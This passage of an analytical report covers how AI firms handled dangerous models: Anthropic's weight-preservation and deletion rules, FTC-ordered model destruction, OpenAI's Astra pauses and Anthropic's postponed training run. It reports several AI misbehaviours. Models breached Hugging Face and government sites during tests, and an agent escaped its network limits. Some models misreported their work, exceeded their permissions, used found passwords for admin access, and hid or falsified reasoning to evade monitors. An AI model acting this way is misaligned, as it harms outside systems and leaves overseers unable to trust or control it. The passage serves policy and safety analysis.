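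The most speculative reason was model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic argued that retirement might affect a model's interests if it has any, and that storing the weights is an inexpensive precaution. It did not claim that its models have such experiences or preferences. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral responses about its retirement.

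Storage serves these purposes only if somebody can run the model again. If Anthropic lost every copy of the key, it would break its promise just as it would by wiping the disks. The company therefore needs spare keys that will last for decades, but RAND's highest security level rules out any way to recover a lost key. More spare keys make accidental loss less likely but give a thief more targets.

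### How the promise fitted with the deletion rule

For about three and a half months, from November 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic had both a public promise to preserve model weights and a policy that could require it to delete them. The two usually did not conflict. Anthropic could delete a model without breaking the promise if it found the model dangerous before release and before much internal use. It had to preserve a released model that it could protect well enough, such as Claude Opus 4, and the policy did not require it to delete such a model.

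The two promises conflicted only if Anthropic had released a model, or used it heavily, and then found that it could not protect the weights to the required standard even in an isolated store. The deletion rule would then have required Anthropic to destroy a model it had promised to keep for the life of the company. The November announcement did not mention the rule or explain which promise would prevail.

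In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. In it, the company added an exception to the preservation promise for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A security emergency might count as an extreme case, but Anthropic did not say whether it would. A month later it dropped the deletion rule, which removed the conflict.

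The order of events is awkward for both Anthropic's critics and its defenders. Model welfare and research are real reasons against deletion, and the 2024 rule did not account for them. But the company resolved the conflict by keeping the promise that was easy to honour and abandoning the one that could have required it to give up a valuable model.

### When the US government ordered companies to destroy models

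Companies have had to delete models for a different reason. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several orders requiring companies to destroy models or algorithms built from improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
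|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, maker of a photo storage app | 2021 | It misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial data used without consent, and any models built from users' photos or videos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo | 2022 | A weight-loss app for children collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent | The improperly collected data and any algorithms built from it |
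| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | It used facial recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any models or algorithms derived from them |

In the first two cases, the FTC wanted to stop the companies from profiting from data they should not have had. The models themselves were not dangerous. Everalbum could lawfully build a similar system from other data, and the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released one. Replacing a model in this way would not work if the model had a dangerous ability, since a replacement trained on properly licensed data could be just as dangerous.

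Rite Aid's case is closer to the problem of dangerous models, because the FTC also objected to what the system did to people. The system's false alarms led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. So in addition to requiring deletion, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years, which prevented the company from installing a new version.

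To show that they had complied, the companies sent the FTC written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum and WW had 90 days to destroy their models. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that had received the images to delete them, along with anything built from them. The FTC can demand further reports and seek fines if a company breaks an order, but in these cases it relied mainly on the sworn statements and did not send inspectors to search for leftover copies.

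OpenAI has given the public only its own unsworn descriptions of how it stored the research model. A sworn statement to the FTC would be considerably stronger evidence, because a false one could lead to prosecution. A regulator could ask for a sworn list of the remaining copies and the people who can decrypt them, and OpenAI could provide it without revealing anything useful to a thief.

The Everalbum order also shows how a regulator can require deletion and still preserve evidence. The company could keep material that the law required it to retain, such as evidence for pending litigation, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. It had to destroy that material once the legal duty ended.

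## OpenAI's Astra models, August to November 2026

OpenAI could lock its research model away without losing much, because only its own staff used it. Astra was harder to withhold because it was the next model OpenAI planned to sell. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra might be its first model to reach the top danger level in its safety policy. It slowed its work on Astra, added protections and released the model four weeks later. At the end of September it withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive and went beyond what users had authorised.

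### What OpenAI must do at High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model opens a new route with no precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, the two levels work as follows:

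| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Due during development | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against both misuse and a misaligned model |
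| Due before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Already due during development |
| Due before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk enough for release |

OpenAI described its protections for High models in detail, but in April 2025 it had not yet worked out those for Critical models. It committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

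OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's 2025 policy, puts security before protection against misuse. If a model is High only in self-improvement, the framework requires just the security controls. These include encryption, strict limits on access and outside audits, but OpenAI doesn't specify how strong an attacker they should stop.

A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework has no rule on deleting weights, so if OpenAI halted a model's development, it would still have dangerous weights to guard.

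### The dispute over the July models

Some critics thought OpenAI should have declared a model Critical in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the internal research model very much appeared to have met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models, which had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days, over the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

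Johnson also saw room for disagreement. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. The other route, in which a model devises a new kind of attack when given a general goal, seems a better fit. The models' task was to do well on a security test, and they came up with the attack on Hugging Face themselves. But OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the strategy was not new.

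OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September it said Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model that label.

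The label would have made little difference to the research model, which OpenAI had already switched off. But the label would have forced OpenAI to define its Critical protections before learning how capable Astra was.

The critics had already complained about internal use in February, when they accused OpenAI of using GPT-5.3-Codex, its first High model in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger, but does not make it a condition in the line that requires the safeguards. Johnson pointed out that the July models clearly had that autonomy, so OpenAI's defence would not work for them.

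### Slowing down in August

OpenAI's first pause began before it had the worrying results on Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development because of safety concerns. Other research and product work continued.

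OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. Its framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's old rule that a model counts as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise, but in this case OpenAI acted as if it had one.

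OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI's various pauses overlapped:

| What OpenAI stopped | When it began | When it ended |
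|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Separately for each piece of work; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Late September | OpenAI set conditions but no date |

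These steps fell short of a complete halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, but the framework's wording on Critical models suggests stopping all development until OpenAI has defined the right protections. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed the finding, and that its new requirements defined those protections. But a company that writes the requirements while its model is delayed has an obvious motive to choose ones it can meet quickly.

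The new protections were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If OpenAI spent $100 million on running models in monitored training and tests, monitoring would add about $20 million. The percentage doesn't apply to other training costs. OpenAI also reported that rebuilding its research systems caused great cost and delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

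Some critics wanted more than that delay. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company was not enough, and that governments should stop the creation of such systems immediately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries.

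### The preparedness team

OpenAI made these decisions while reorganising the staff who assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among senior people in existing teams. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the effects of AI that improves itself.

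OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper had described a similar arrangement, so it and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether these people still form a team.

The change could help, because specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and managers can easily ignore a separate risk team. But a separate team can compare dangers across subjects and object to a release without answering to the people building the product. OpenAI had previously dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

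There is no evidence that the reorganisation weakened the decision on Astra, which was cautious and came about a week later. The Safety Advisory Group has the formal duty to review test results. TNW suggested judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or left others to discover it. OpenAI did announce the September pause, though the *Wall Street Journal* was first to report that the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

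### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the main evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

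OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release. It had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, kept separate programs that screen for abuse, and made the model more cautious with accounts that looked risky. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone, because an attacker can try more than once. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59 percent (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

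OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's full hacking ability. The first testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In June, Anthropic had similarly offered Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

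OpenAI relied on better training to prevent unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and gave the models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never tried.

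A score of zero is encouraging but doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of scoring zero in 100 tests. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The second layer also had a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. That is a fair reason to prefer Astra to Sol, but it makes the case for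 release depend more on the model behaving well and less on OpenAI's ability to catch it behaving badly.

OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened internal access to them. New Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

These steps probably improved the security of the weights, but OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning about it, far less time than RAND thinks a company needs to reach SL3. OpenAI has put strong limits on how customers use a Critical model, but if the *Financial Times* was right about the company's security level in December, a determined state could still steal the weights.

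### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI's new isolation measures failed at least once in September. On 20 September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that it had assumed this could not happen when it argued that the run was safe. It stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It planned to resume after confirming that the flaw was fixed and testing the system further.

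The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing several other incidents from the summer. In one, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. In another, they found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education but collected only public information. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

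On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

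The second problem, excessive persistence, was closely related to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task. Suppose an agent is updating a sales report and can't open one of the files. An agent that gives up too easily leaves the figures out, while one that is too persistent might open the file with a colleague's password. The user wants the agent to look for another permitted source and, if there isn't one, to ask. Training that rewards finished work can make a model too persistent, and Jain said that the right balance was still difficult to find.

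News reports differ on how final the decision was. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while Associated Press (2026) called the decision a delay. The difference may be mostly wording, because OpenAI dropped the version it had tested but planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6.

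Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancelled launch was announced.

### Dangerous ability and poor behaviour

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra mainly because of its capabilities, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. This distinction was not always clear at the time. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that GPT-6 Astra was misaligned. But in OpenAI's published tests, it was the company's best-aligned model so far.

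A developer can release a model with a dangerous ability if it can control who uses that ability. OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill in place and added safeguards. Such safeguards help less with a model that misreports its own work, because it deceives honest customers. Monitoring may catch some cases, but retraining the model is the better remedy.

The two problems also require different evidence. One working exploit against a well-defended browser is strong proof of ability. But behaviour depends on the model's instructions and tools, and a model may behave better if it detects a test. A developer therefore needs many varied tests before it can trust a model's behaviour, and a few bad results may not show how often customers would encounter the problem.

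OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This form of the marginal-risk argument makes some sense for hacking skill that attackers could get elsewhere. It doesn't work for deception, because a rival's dishonest agent would not make OpenAI's any less harmful to the people who use it.

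Poor behaviour matters much more in a highly capable model. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to deploy partly because it shows very few signs of deception. OpenAI had relied on good alignment to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would have undermined the same argument for releasing it.

GPT-6.1 Astra was probably Critical in cybersecurity too, since OpenAI gave that rating to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, its weights need as much protection as those of the released models. A thief would want them for hacking and could try to train away the model's unreliable behaviour. If staff use the model, it could also exceed its permissions on OpenAI's own systems.

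OpenAI has not announced deleting any Astra model. It kept the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra for further work, which requires the weights. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the 20 September incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It is unclear from that statement whether OpenAI kept that model's weights, and IANS did not report that it had deleted them.

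Deletion would have been an extreme response to either problem. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in what it called its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Deleting a model because it behaves badly would throw away most of that work when further training might fix the fault. Dangerous ability is a better reason for deletion, because a thief could still use the weights however well the model behaved. But OpenAI had decided to sell a model with that ability, so deleting an unreleased version would have removed little of the danger.

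### The unfinished revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it repeated the 2025 thresholds and apparently had not yet made the update.

OpenAI may have revised the framework since August, but in November it was still using the same three categories and two levels. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and the first model OpenAI had released to reach High in self-improvement.

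The same system card shows why a revision should cover behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The omission of known obstacles resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. This fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI may have been right to release the model.

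Outsiders can't check that judgement against the 2025 framework, which sets no limit on how deceptive a model may be. It lists undermining safeguards, including through deception, only as a subject for further research. Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment, but also of a trade-off. A revised framework could state in advance what rate of false reports or unauthorised actions would prevent a release, so that OpenAI would not have to decide this each time a finished product is ready for release.

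## Anthropic's postponed training run, late 2026

A developer doesn't have to guard or delete a model it hasn't trained. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026, but postponed this to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay of at least six weeks in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

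### What the extra weeks are for

Amodei said Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the new model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Meanwhile its smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

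To make theft harder, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which would also protect its methods. Where it can, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps write, to depend less on other companies' security.

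Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called this typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. If the search found 95 percent of all the issues, about 950 would be left, and a skilled intruder might need only a few.

To improve alignment, Anthropic is reworking its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks. The data must be ready before the run starts, which is a good reason to delay the run. Reinforcement learning comes later, so Anthropic could have improved those tasks during pretraining. Before using major new techniques in training, the company also checks whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

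Dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, have moved to security, alignment and related work. More than 100 others are also moving.

### The earlier rule on pausing

Under its 2025 policy, if Anthropic had a model that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard but could not yet meet that standard, it would compare any model in pretraining with that model. If the new model became equally or more capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the required security was in place. The company dropped this rule in February 2026, along with its promise to delete weights.

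| | Pause rule in the 2025 policy | Delay of November 2026 | Law proposed by Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop | A model in pretraining matches one that lacks the required security | Anthropic wants better security and alignment | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security |
| Stage | During pretraining | Before pretraining | Training or deployment |
| Condition for going ahead | Anthropic meets the ASL-3 Security Standard | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | The developer meets the standard for that level of capability |
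| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | A government authority |

The old rule would probably not have stopped the new run. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, and it never wrote an equivalent rule for the next level, which was to include protection against theft by states. In that respect the delay goes further than the old rule. But the old rule required Anthropic to meet a specific standard, and the company has not published one for January.

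The old rule also had a practical weakness, because a pause would have begun only after the unfinished model matched one that Anthropic could not protect. The company would then have had two dangerous sets of weights to guard or delete. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it interrupted work on its Astra models. Delaying the start of training prevents this, as long as security is ready before the new model becomes dangerous.

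### Why waiting is easier than deleting or storing

Before pretraining, no weights exist, so a thief has nothing to copy and the developer has no backups or checkpoints to track down and no encryption key to look after. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models also doesn't apply, because nobody has released or used the model.

Waiting is also easier for executives to accept than deleting a finished model that the company has already paid for. A company that waits still has most of the training budget and can use its chips for other work. If it later decides that it was too cautious, it can start the run and will have lost only time.

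A hypothetical timetable shows how much a six-week delay could matter. Suppose that pretraining takes four months, the unfinished model becomes dangerous halfway through, and better security will be ready in mid-March. If the run starts in mid-November, dangerous checkpoints exist from mid-January and are kept under the old security for two months. If it starts six weeks later, they are kept under the old security for only about two weeks. With a 20 percent yearly chance of theft under the old security, the delay reduces the chance that a dangerous checkpoint is stolen before the upgrade from 3.7 percent to about 0.9 percent.

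The delay helps only by giving Anthropic time to finish the security work. If the upgrade also slips by six weeks, the model will be as exposed as it would have been without the delay. Anthropic's willingness to extend the delay therefore matters more than its planned length.

Delaying the run also does not protect Anthropic's existing models. It may give thieves more reason to steal their weights, which remain on the company's servers, because those models will be its best for longer. The restricted clusters should help to protect the weights, but the *Financial Times* reported in early December that Anthropic was still at or just below RAND's SL3, which is not designed to stop theft by states.

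No one can test a model before training it, so a developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models, the data and the planned computing power. If the developer underestimates them, it may start the run with too little protection. A sensible policy would combine a decision before the run with checks during it, similar to those in Anthropic's old rule.

### Finished models that Anthropic held back

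Anthropic is also holding back finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company did so because safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches.

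Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During this time, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Once they have cleared it for internal use, they may use it for work on security, alignment and safety. The company may lengthen the wait.

The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon, and he called allowing it "dangerous and ill-advised". Waiting gives researchers time to study a model before it influences the next one.

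A two-week wait would restrict research only slightly. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, the newest one would be unavailable for capabilities research about 12 percent of the time. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, that would rise to between 50 and 75 percent. Research would slow by less than these percentages, because staff could still use the previous model. The rule would also need to cover checkpoints, since staff could use a nearly finished model for the same research before the 14 days begin.

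### Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to permanently withhold the most capable models from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

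Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others expected to find a technical solution. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

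Outsiders can't check the most alarming of these accounts, since the sources are anonymous and the models are secret. But Anthropic's reply is right on the main point. Keeping a model internal stops the public from asking it for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, though several other dangers remain.

Theft and misuse by employees are still possible, and the weights may be worth more to a spy if nobody can buy access to the model.

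The model may also do harm by itself. Most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some broke into websites, so far without serious consequences.

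*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plans, says Anthropic's share prospectus described a cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real company's system. The model then collected more passwords and changed settings. Three other Anthropic models also got into outside systems without permission. Keeping these models off the market would not have prevented any of this, because it happened during testing.

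Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. If that is common, a company could use a model for months without knowing that the model was working against instructions.

Internal use of a model can also speed up the development of more dangerous ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR believed AI assistance was a large part of the reason. A company that stopped releasing models but kept using them for research might slow down very little. This is the strongest reason for the 14-day wait, which restricts what staff do with a model as well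 as who can buy it.

Keeping models internal would also concentrate power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic made that result public, but a company could secretly use the same abilities for its own advantage. Outside researchers would have fewer chances to find a model's faults, and governments might not know what it could do.

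One compromise is to keep a model secret and sell only limited products built on it, for example for science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits and have fewer ways to misuse the model. But the model would still be running, and Business Today's *Stop training new models* notes that researchers warn of risks from internal testing and use too. If a company can't control a model in its own tests, switching it off is much safer than using it privately.

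### A government power to stop training

Amodei wants the law to cover models before and after release. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the danger before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models. The authorities could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
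- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- **Capability thresholds.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

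A power to block training could stop a company from creating weights it can't protect. It would also address Anthropic's argument, made when the company weakened its own policy in February, that a careful company gains little by stopping alone. Amodei now argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one careless developer can endanger the public even if the rest behave well.

A regulator would find this power difficult to use well. Before a run, it would have to rely largely on the company's own predictions, and blocking a harmless model would be expensive. During a run, it would have more evidence, but there would also be checkpoints to protect. Amodei's outline doesn't specify what security standard a company would have to meet. The choice between something like SL3, which companies could reach within about a year, and SL4 would make a large difference.

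### Objections from both sides

A company that waits alone may let its rivals get ahead. Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeded six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. If a rival then trained an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, the public might be no safer.

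This objection is weaker against a short delay for security than against an open-ended pause, because preventing a theft can reduce the danger whatever rivals do. Amodei also believes that good practices spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. That may work for measures that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up weeks of progress.

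If the law required every American company to wait equally long, their order would remain largely unchanged, but Chinese developers could catch up. A lead of six to 12 months over them leaves some room for a wait of two or three months, though repeated waits could use it up. Amodei proposes keeping strict controls on chip exports while seeking a safety agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, he argued that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown.

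Critics also point out that Anthropic chose its own standard and will judge whether it has met it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can verify when the run begins. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where the only reason it gave at the time was protection against theft. The prospectus is evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It doesn't show that the extra time was enough, or that the run would otherwise have been ready in November.

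The financial cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The company had released its newest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay, though it may have set the company back against its rivals.

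Embedded evaluators could check the dates, inspect the new clusters and report whether staff followed the 14-day rule. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless failing one has consequences. A government with the power to block training could impose a consequence, if it was willing to use that power.

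David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Sacks said in October 2025 that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was using fear to win favourable rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November proposals. He argued that established companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, and that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulator honest.

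Albergotti thinks that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe in the danger. That answers the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company. A better reply is that several of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the rules. The authorities could also block Anthropic's own models. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare most small firms, but a newcomer that caught up would have to comply in full. Le Pogam's question about the regulator is still fair, because an official who can stop any training run has great power over the industry.

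Others think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a law with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or how he would find out he was wrong.
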